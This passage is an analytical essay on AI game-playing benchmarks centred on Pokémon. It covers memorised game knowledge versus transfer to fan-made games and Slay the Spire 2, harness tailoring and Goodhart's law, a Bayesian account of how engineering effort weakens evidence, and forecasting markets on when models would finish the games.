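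One plausible reason for the difference is that a mistake in a battle makes later turns harder. Karten and colleagues observed that weaker models "panic" after a small tactical error and make further mistakes until they lose a battle they could still have won. In a typical maths or coding test, each question is separate, so a wrong answer doesn't make the next one harder. The models also played through a harness that turns the battle into text and can search ahead, so some of the variation may come from how well each model works with it.

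A weak correlation with other tests also makes battle scores less useful for predicting performance on other tasks. Battling may measure a general ability that standard benchmarks miss, such as reasoning about an opponent's hidden information, or it may measure something that matters only in Pokémon. To find out, researchers would have to check whether battle scores predict performance in other games with hidden information. None of this applies directly to speedrunning, which requires an agent to navigate for hours, whereas a battle lasts 20 to 100 turns.

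### What a model knows before it starts

Language models can learn from data that AI projects release publicly, as well as from guides that people write. Karten and colleagues released more than 4 million battle records reconstructed from human games and 18 million from games between AI agents. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published 298 complete runs of the card game Slay the Spire 2, along with the agent's prompts, memories and strategy notes. If a company collects such files for training, its next model may learn from earlier agents' mistakes without anyone planning it. Viewers suspect that something similar helped Fable 5 in FireRed.

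*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models' recall of several Pokémon games by asking how to progress through them. Leading models answered almost perfectly for Red and Crystal. GPT-5, for example, correctly explained that the player gets past the thirsty guards blocking the way into Saffron City by giving them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A new player would have to discover this by exploring.

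Such knowledge can mislead a model about the same guards. Fujinuma and colleagues cite Zhang's observation that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea at a point where the game required soda. The guards want tea in the 2004 remakes, but in Red and Blue they accept any drink from the machine. A model that relies on knowledge of the wrong version may spend hours searching for an item that doesn't exist in its game, while a model with no knowledge of either version would have a reason to talk to the guards and take the hint.

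High scores on famous games are hard to interpret. If an agent goes straight to the right building, it may have planned well from what it saw, or it may have remembered a guide.

### Pokémon games with an unfamiliar story

Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism are fan-made games that resemble the official ones but take place in new regions and add some new mechanics. The models' answers about how to progress through them were less than 30% correct. Researchers can therefore use these games to remove most of the memorised route while keeping the style of play roughly constant.

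Ashok and colleagues ran the same agent, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, on both kinds of game. Its harness had tools for perception, mapping and memory but supplied no facts about the game and read nothing from the emulator's memory. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, the agent planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town, although it had seen nothing in the game to show that this would work. Within 100 rounds it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival, walked to the next city and collected the parcel for Oak. While it was on the way to deliver the parcel, its memory failed and it kept trying to choose a first creature again.

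In Brown, the agent left the house, went into other houses and talked to people. To get its first creature, it only had to walk south to the neighbouring town, where the professor is, but it never tried to leave the starting town and eventually got stuck in a loop. The results on the second pair of games were similar. The agent soon got its first creature in Crystal but never did in Prism.

This is much better evidence than the Tuxemon comparison that familiarity matters, because the agent's reasoning shows it using remembered knowledge. The agent could still walk, open doors and hold conversations in Brown, so its basic skills carried over. But it didn't know where to go and was bad at finding out. The two pairs of games also differ in layout and in their early errands, and we can't infer from one fairly small model how the strongest models would do. If Anthropic's account of the FireRed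 run is right, Fable 5 can finish a Pokémon game from screenshots, far beyond where this agent got stuck in Red. Running Fable 5 on Brown would be a good test of how much that ability depends on knowing the story.

### Slay the Spire 2

Another way to avoid memorised guides is to use a game that came out after a model's training data ends. Slay the Spire 2 entered early access in March 2026. The player fights turn-based battles with a deck of cards, adds new cards after most fights, and starts over after losing. The cards on offer, the enemies and the map change every time, so a memorised route is useless. Difficulty levels run from 0 to 10.

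In January 2026, a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would match a top player with 50 hours of experience at this sequel by the end of the year. The AI would have to use a general-purpose harness, with no guides in its training data and no special training on the game. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog post that reviewed these forecasts in August, the forecaster said they chose the sequel because there was probably much more to memorise about the first game. The post judged that AI hadn't yet met the standard.

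Results have since improved a lot at the highest difficulty. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report results for both general models and networks they trained specifically for the game. The table combines their figures with those from Cheng and colleagues and from Planned Obsolescence.

| Player | Difficulty | Runs won |
|---|---|---|
| General models on a public benchmark | 0 | None, in five configurations |
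| Human players, according to the developer | 0 | 16% |
| Language model in AgenticSTS, no stored notes | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| The same with strategy notes | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| AgenticSTS, as cited in the August review | 2 | 0 of 21 |
| Best general models, operating the game as a computer user | 10 | Up to 35% |
| Runs uploaded by human players | 10 | 11% to 20% |
| AlphaDefect's trained networks | 10 | 62% to 77% |

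The human percentages are similar at levels 0 and 10 because beginners play at level 0, while the people who upload level 10 runs have usually had a lot of practice. The gain from strategy notes in AgenticSTS may be luck, since a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the notes had no effect. The 0 of 21 result at level 2 presumably covers only some of the project's runs, since the agent attempted levels 6 to 8 in another series where each win raised the difficulty.

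The 35% is the most interesting figure for transfer because it suggests that general models can play a recent game at its hardest setting better than most people who upload their runs, although the versions of the game differ. It doesn't settle the forecast, since we don't know how a top player with 50 hours of practice would score, or what the models' training data included. A new game also doesn't stay unfamiliar for long. By May 2026, a public database already listed 576 cards, 293 relics and 115 monsters from Slay the Spire 2. Training data from that summer could include plenty of advice on the game, and even an older model's training data would cover the strategy of the first game.

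ARC-AGI-3 avoided this problem at launch by using newly invented games, but Ashok and colleagues argue that those games are too simple to represent a game like Brown, where an agent has to manage its possessions and pursue goals over thousands of steps. A long, complicated game absent from all models' training data would be a stronger test, but researchers would have to keep replacing it.

### The player, the harness and the method

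Ashok and colleagues also tested whether practising on one game makes an agent better at its sequel. They chose ten games from five series and wrote 50 short tasks for each, such as unlocking a door or winning a fight. Agents could practise only on the first game of each series, without guides or rewards from the game.

In one method, the open model Gemma 4 set itself tasks, judged its own attempts and learned to imitate those it judged successful. Its average success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, with a larger drop on games it hadn't practised on. In Crystal, the rate fell from 36% to 4%. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model often wrongly judged its attempts successful and so learned bad habits.

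Another method was to explore the practice game for unfamiliar screens, then have a model write a guide from what happened. This raised success on the unseen Sword of Hope 2 from 66% to 72%, but lowered it on Crystal and both Deja Vu games. Across all ten games, the average rose by less than a percentage point. With 50 tasks per game, the gain on Sword of Hope 2 is only three tasks, so this is weak evidence that the guides carried over to other games.

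A harness can also be reused with a different model. Cheng and colleagues saved the memories and strategy notes that their agent used in Slay the Spire 2 and gave them to models from the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The results varied by model, so notes that help one model may not help another. The harness's general design may transfer better than the notes. It builds a new prompt for each decision from the rules, the current state and a few relevant notes, an approach that would also make sense in other games that software can describe in text.

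The best evidence that a method carries over comes from Chen and colleagues. Slay the Spire 2 has several characters, each with its own cards and style of play, and AlphaDefect needs a separate network for each. Training each network took between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. In November 2026 the developer added a sixth character, the Fool, and by 24 November Chen and colleagues had trained a network that won 62.2% of its runs with the Fool at the highest difficulty.

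However, they already had a way to run the game quickly without its graphics and had worked out how to describe its cards and enemies to a network. This preparation matters a great deal. In a test with another character, a network that couldn't tell which cards, relics and enemies were present never won a run. Removing the software's calculations of what each card would do lowered another network's performance by 8.3 percentage points. For a different game, a team could reuse the training method but would have to redo much of this preparation.

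## What a solved benchmark is worth as evidence

The transfer tests don't show whether a model that has finished Pokémon could also run a long project at work. People who follow the field disagree about how much finishing the game should count as evidence, partly because they disagree about what the game tests and partly because so many developers have worked on getting models through it.

### Whether Pokémon tests agency

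Graham Neubig, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for Pokémon by comparing it with ordinary tests, which mostly grade separate answers to separate questions. In the Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried, he said Pokémon lets people follow a model's reasoning and its progress towards a goal over a long period, which is closer to the work users now give AI. Hershey added that the game is much less constrained than Pong and other games researchers used earlier. Building Claude's harness also taught him how to give an agent a usable memory, and he often passes such lessons on to Anthropic's customers.

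The failures on the streams support this view. A model that mistakenly treats a cave as finished and deletes its notes on it could easily make the same mistake with a project.

One critic argued in 2025 that Pokémon was never a good test of open-ended agency, meaning the ability to break a distant goal into steps and keep working toward it. The game does much of this for the player. It blocks the road until the player has dealt with the next obstacle, and the player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader. An agent with a reasonable chance at each obstacle can therefore finish the game despite many mistakes.

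An agent that keeps its progress after each failure can finish a long game even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a game has 50 obstacles and an agent gets past each one on 5% of its tries. If it keeps its progress, it will eventually finish, after an average of 20 tries per obstacle, or 1,000 in all. If every failure sent the player back to the start, even an agent that passed each obstacle 90% of the time would finish only about once in 200 attempts. Pokémon is much closer to the first case, whereas many real projects include mistakes that nobody can undo.

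Blundering wasn't always enough, and Opus 4.6 never got out of Victory Road. Blundering also works poorly in the Safari Zone, where the player pays for each visit and can take only a limited number of steps. Viewers had feared that Claude would get stuck there, but according to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 got through relatively smoothly, in 8,000 steps, because it took better notes and searched in a fairly disciplined way.

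Finishing times also help to separate a competent agent from a lucky one. In the example above, an agent that passes each obstacle half the time needs about 100 tries instead of 1,000. The critic's argument therefore counts more against Gemini's first completion, which took 813 hours, than against Fable 5's run of roughly 50 hours. But because the game sets the order of the tasks, even a fast run is weak evidence that an agent could plan a project whose steps nobody has laid out, especially when the model has read the walkthroughs.

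### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Early on, few people had reason to work on Pokémon scores, so an agent that got far probably had memory and planning abilities that would be useful elsewhere. Once developers wanted the score itself, they could also raise it, without cheating, through work that had no use outside the game.

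Even Claude's comparatively light harness contains such work. A trader on the prediction market *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* quoted a chat in which the developers of the Claude and Gemini streams discussed oddities in Pokémon Red. The game's data includes unreachable doorways and a list of neighbouring squares that the character can't walk between, which the game handles separately from walls. Both developers had written special code for this list, and the Claude stream's developer had read the game's disassembled program to understand it.

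The market's creator, who goes by Sketchy, remarked that the benchmark was "getting goodhart'ed pretty quickly". Commenters on another market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, had anticipated this. One worried that the race might turn into a contest in writing harnesses. Another imagined a program that would finish Pokémon every time but be unable to do anything else. It would read the game's random-number seed from memory and look up a complete list of button presses for that seed, which by the commenter's count would take only 256 lists.

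A score can be useful for comparing models if the amount of tailoring stays roughly constant. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* calls the Claude stream the best test of underlying progress because other projects give their models significantly more help. Hershey changed his harness between models, but those changes were small compared with the differences between his harness and Gemini's. Goodhart's law has therefore mostly made comparisons between companies less reliable. But keeping the harness constant doesn't keep scores comparable if a company trains its next model on the game.

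### How effort changes the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a success should count. Let $G$ mean that a system is generally capable, in the sense that it would also cope with long tasks nobody had prepared it for, and let $S$ mean that it finishes the game. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid S)}{P(\text{not }G\mid S)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(S\mid G)}{P(S\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

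Suppose the odds that a system is generally capable are even before the test, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The probabilities of success used here and in the table are invented. With little tailored effort, a generally capable system finishes with probability 0.6 and one that is not generally capable with probability 0.1. A success then raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. With heavy effort, the probabilities of finishing are 0.95 and 0.7, and a success raises the odds to only 1.36 to 1, or 58%. After a failure, the calculation uses the probabilities of failing instead, which are 0.4 and 0.9 with little effort and 0.05 and 0.3 with heavy effort. The table adds two further cases.

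| Preparation | Succeeds if generally capable | Succeeds if not | Belief in general capability after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little tailored effort | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |
| Heavy tailored effort | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
| An aid that removes an unrelated obstacle | 0.90 | 0.15 | 86% | 11% |
| Ten independent tries with little effort | Over 0.99 | 0.65 | 61% | Under 1% |

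Heavy engineering effort makes success weaker evidence of general capability and failure stronger evidence against it. It also makes the test less accurate overall. In this example, someone who judged a system generally capable if it succeeded and not if it failed would be right 75% of the time with little effort and 62.5% of the time with heavy effort. Failures after heavy effort are very informative, but they happen in fewer than one case in five.

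Help doesn't always have this effect. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says that reading pixelated graphics is arguably a separate ability from general reasoning. If so, an aid that describes the screen might help a generally capable system a lot and do little for a system that can't plan. The third row covers this kind of aid, which leaves success as convincing as before and makes failure more convincing. An aid belongs in the second row or the third depending on how much progress a system without the ability in question could make with it.

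Repeated attempts have much the same effect as heavy effort. Sketchy's rules let a model try as often as its developer liked, as long as it didn't use saved games excessively. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent tries.

People who disagree about a Pokémon result often disagree about the 0.7, the chance that heavy effort would get a less capable system through the game. The Jev run suggests this chance can be high, since Jev couldn't read the screen. Nobody has measured it for harnesses that leave more to the model.

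### Low scores soon after launch

Claude's three badges in early 2025 were weak evidence that AI systems lacked ability, because little effort went into its first attempts compared with what came later. In the example, a system that fails after little effort still has a 31% chance of being generally capable. A low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning that nobody has yet done enough to get the system's best performance.

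Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue a little over two months after Claude's stream began, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the stream that AI systems of that generation couldn't finish a Pokémon game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* concluded only that Claude was held back by poor memory and poor executive function (roughly, the ability to manage its own work), and later Claude models kept getting stuck in similar ways for another year. The early score indicated the model's weaknesses fairly well, even though it was a poor guide to what people could build around a model.

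One way to check whether a low score reflects weak elicitation is to give the model more resources and see if the score rises. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this on seven non-game benchmarks. On five of them, the team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with a simple shared harness, far more tokens than usual and up to 999 submissions per run.

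| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
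| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains behind the averages also vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Repeated submissions were scored leniently, because a task counted as solved if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

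A low score on Humanity's Last Exam with the usual budget could therefore be misleading, while a larger budget would hardly change a low score on SWE-Bench Pro. To judge whether a score is still rising at the largest budget $B$, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points. This converts the gain from the last doubling into a rate per tenfold increase. If the last doubling raises a score from 40 to 43, $g$ is about 10. They describe the remaining growth as weak if $g$ is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

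On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their final scores were probably lower than they could reach with more tokens. On The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score. That plateau is better evidence of a real limit than a low score on a small token budget, although a different harness might still raise the score.

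A small budget also tends to hide progress. The newer models solved harder tasks and were more reliable, and their advantage was clearest at large budgets. If evaluators keep the budget that suited last year's models, they may increasingly underestimate newer ones.

### Forecasts and the rules behind them

People were poor at predicting in 2025 when AI would finish Pokémon, which suggests that early scores are hard to interpret. In April, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, gave a 4% chance that any model would finish Red or Blue by 8 May and a 54% chance by 15 September. Gemini finished on 2 May.

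It wasn't clear whether this run should count. The rules disqualified a run if a human told the model to take a specific action, and Zhang had told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key. He said this was a bug in the original game. The market's creator called it a fine line, since a human player might also never get past that point without being told. The ruling makes little difference to the traders' record, because Gemini's second run finished around 8 June, and they had given only a 6% chance of a completion by then.

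Forecasts for Claude erred in the opposite direction. In March 2025, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that Claude would finish on 13 July, with a 4.9% chance of it finishing after the end of the year. Claude finished in May 2026. The forecast figures come from an early copy of Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025), when the question had only five forecasters. A viewer who commented on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* accepted part of the blame, having regularly given the forecasters updates and impressions. The viewer thought the community did much better on a new question for 2026, where forecasts from February onwards mostly pointed to May or June.

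A misjudgment of engineering effort would explain both errors. Forecasters didn't foresee how much Zhang would add to Gemini's harness during the run, or how long Hershey would let Claude struggle. The forecasts for Claude were probably also too optimistic about the models, because several new versions came out in 2025 without finishing the game. The two sets of forecasts were also inconsistent. If Claude alone had a 50% chance of finishing by mid-July, the chance for any model had to be at least that high, but the Manifold traders put it at 17% a month later. So few people took part that neither forecast is good evidence of what experts in general believed.

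The rules of Sketchy's market caused problems. They required a model to finish a standard Pokémon game with little help from ordinary software and without help aimed at specific obstacles during the run. Sketchy considered Claude's pathfinder "a little bit cheating" and wrote that something roughly twice as bad might not count.

In May, Sketchy excluded Gemini's first run because Zhang had added a helper for boulder puzzles partway through. In June, Sketchy accepted the second run, which had the same helper from the start. A trader reported that Zhang had made only two small fixes since it began, one for moving characters that blocked the way and one for trees that Gemini had already learned to cut. Another trader objected to the map, which recorded every square Gemini had seen and listed the ones it could reach. Sketchy was inclined to think the map wasn't twice as bad as Claude's pathfinder,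 called the run "on the edge" and let it count. The market resolved to yes on 10 June.

The rule against help with specific obstacles applied only during a run, so the same piece of engineering disqualified one run and was acceptable in the next. The traders largely agreed on what Gemini and Zhang had done but disagreed about the rule.

Forecasts were more accurate for benchmarks where many companies were competing and past scores showed a trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

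| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some forecasters had an advantage, because OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was still open. The largest miss was on Cybench. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which was an error about the companies rather than the models.

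Some forecasters allowed for concentrated effort when predicting scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were optimising for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly to the ceiling once they start climbing, but the result fell short of their forecasts. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were to blame. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so its practical ceiling in 2025 may have been much lower than the forecasters assumed.

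The researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in this survey, even though she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to her review on Planned Obsolescence. For 2026, she gave about an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Her forecast required that the AI have no special training on the game and no more help than Claude's harness provided.

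In August, Cotra judged on Planned Obsolescence that this had already happened, mainly because of Fable 5's FireRed run. But that run took about 1.7 times as long as an average player's, so "at least as well" is generous, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the condition on training. Cotra thinks it is fairer to compare the computation each player used. She puts a child's brain at about $10^{15}$ operations a second and a leading model at about $4\times10^{11}$ per token. On those figures, 30 hours of a child's play uses as much computation as 270 million tokens, or 1,500 tokens a second for 50 hours. A model writes far fewer than that, although it also has to process its notes and history. The brain estimate is very rough, and the comparison leaves out everything Fable 5 learned about Pokémon in training.

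### Ways to keep benchmarks informative

Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks people worry too much about saturation. On the organisation's podcast, he said that even a benchmark that AI solves on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also pointed out that some tests last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, despite the arrival of reasoning models.

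One objection to making new benchmarks is that they take more and more work and don't last long. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts that they are getting more expensive, but argues that the information they provide is also becoming more valuable. In his own project, MirrorCode, agents have to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and he can make the benchmark harder by choosing larger programs. Even so, before he released it, models could already do many of the tasks he had made early in the project.

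Adamczewski is less confident than Burnham about what a high score implies. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA questions, he would have expected much larger economic effects than those that followed. Burnham replies that people should expect a model to do well only on tasks like those in the benchmark, so they should choose tasks they care about. That advice is hard to apply to Pokémon because hardly anyone needs an AI to finish the game.

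Several remedies could make game scores more informative, but each protects a different use of the score.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, light harness | Comparisons between successive models | Training on the game; underestimating what a better harness could do |
| Hidden or new games | Evidence of general ability | Training on similar games |
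| Speed scores | Differences between systems that all finish | Gains from work on that one game |
| Effort reports | The meaning of a single result | Incomplete or inaccurate reports |
| Retirement | Trust in headline scores | The same thing happening to the next benchmark |

Burnham favours keeping some tests moderately secret and low-profile, such as Epoch AI's chess puzzles, so that companies have little reason to optimise for them. He has also heard the idea of trying AI on whichever new video game is popular. Adamczewski doubts that success at a random new game would reveal much about how an AI would do as an office temp. Burnham suggests testing this directly, with one hidden benchmark for games and another for dull office work. Scores that rose together would be evidence of a general ability. He concedes that a company might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of the hidden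 tests.

Reporting how much effort developers put in would help even if the benchmark stayed the same. In the Bayesian example, readers who learn that a system succeeded, and think it equally likely that its developers put in little effort or a lot, would raise their belief in its general capability to 66%. If they also learned the level of effort, that figure would be 86% for little effort or 58% for a lot. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, along with rules such as the number of submissions allowed. Companies may be less willing to disclose how much they trained a model on the game.

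Retiring the benchmark would take away a test that people understand, a drawback the other remedies mostly avoid. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* argues that a less famous game that depends less on vision would be a better test, but none of the alternatives people have tried has attracted nearly as much interest. Much of what the public learned about Claude's memory and vision came from viewers who knew Pokémon well enough to see exactly what it was doing wrong. Developers could stop treating completion of Red as a headline result but still test new models on it occasionally, since it would be useful to know if one got stuck in Mt. Moon again.
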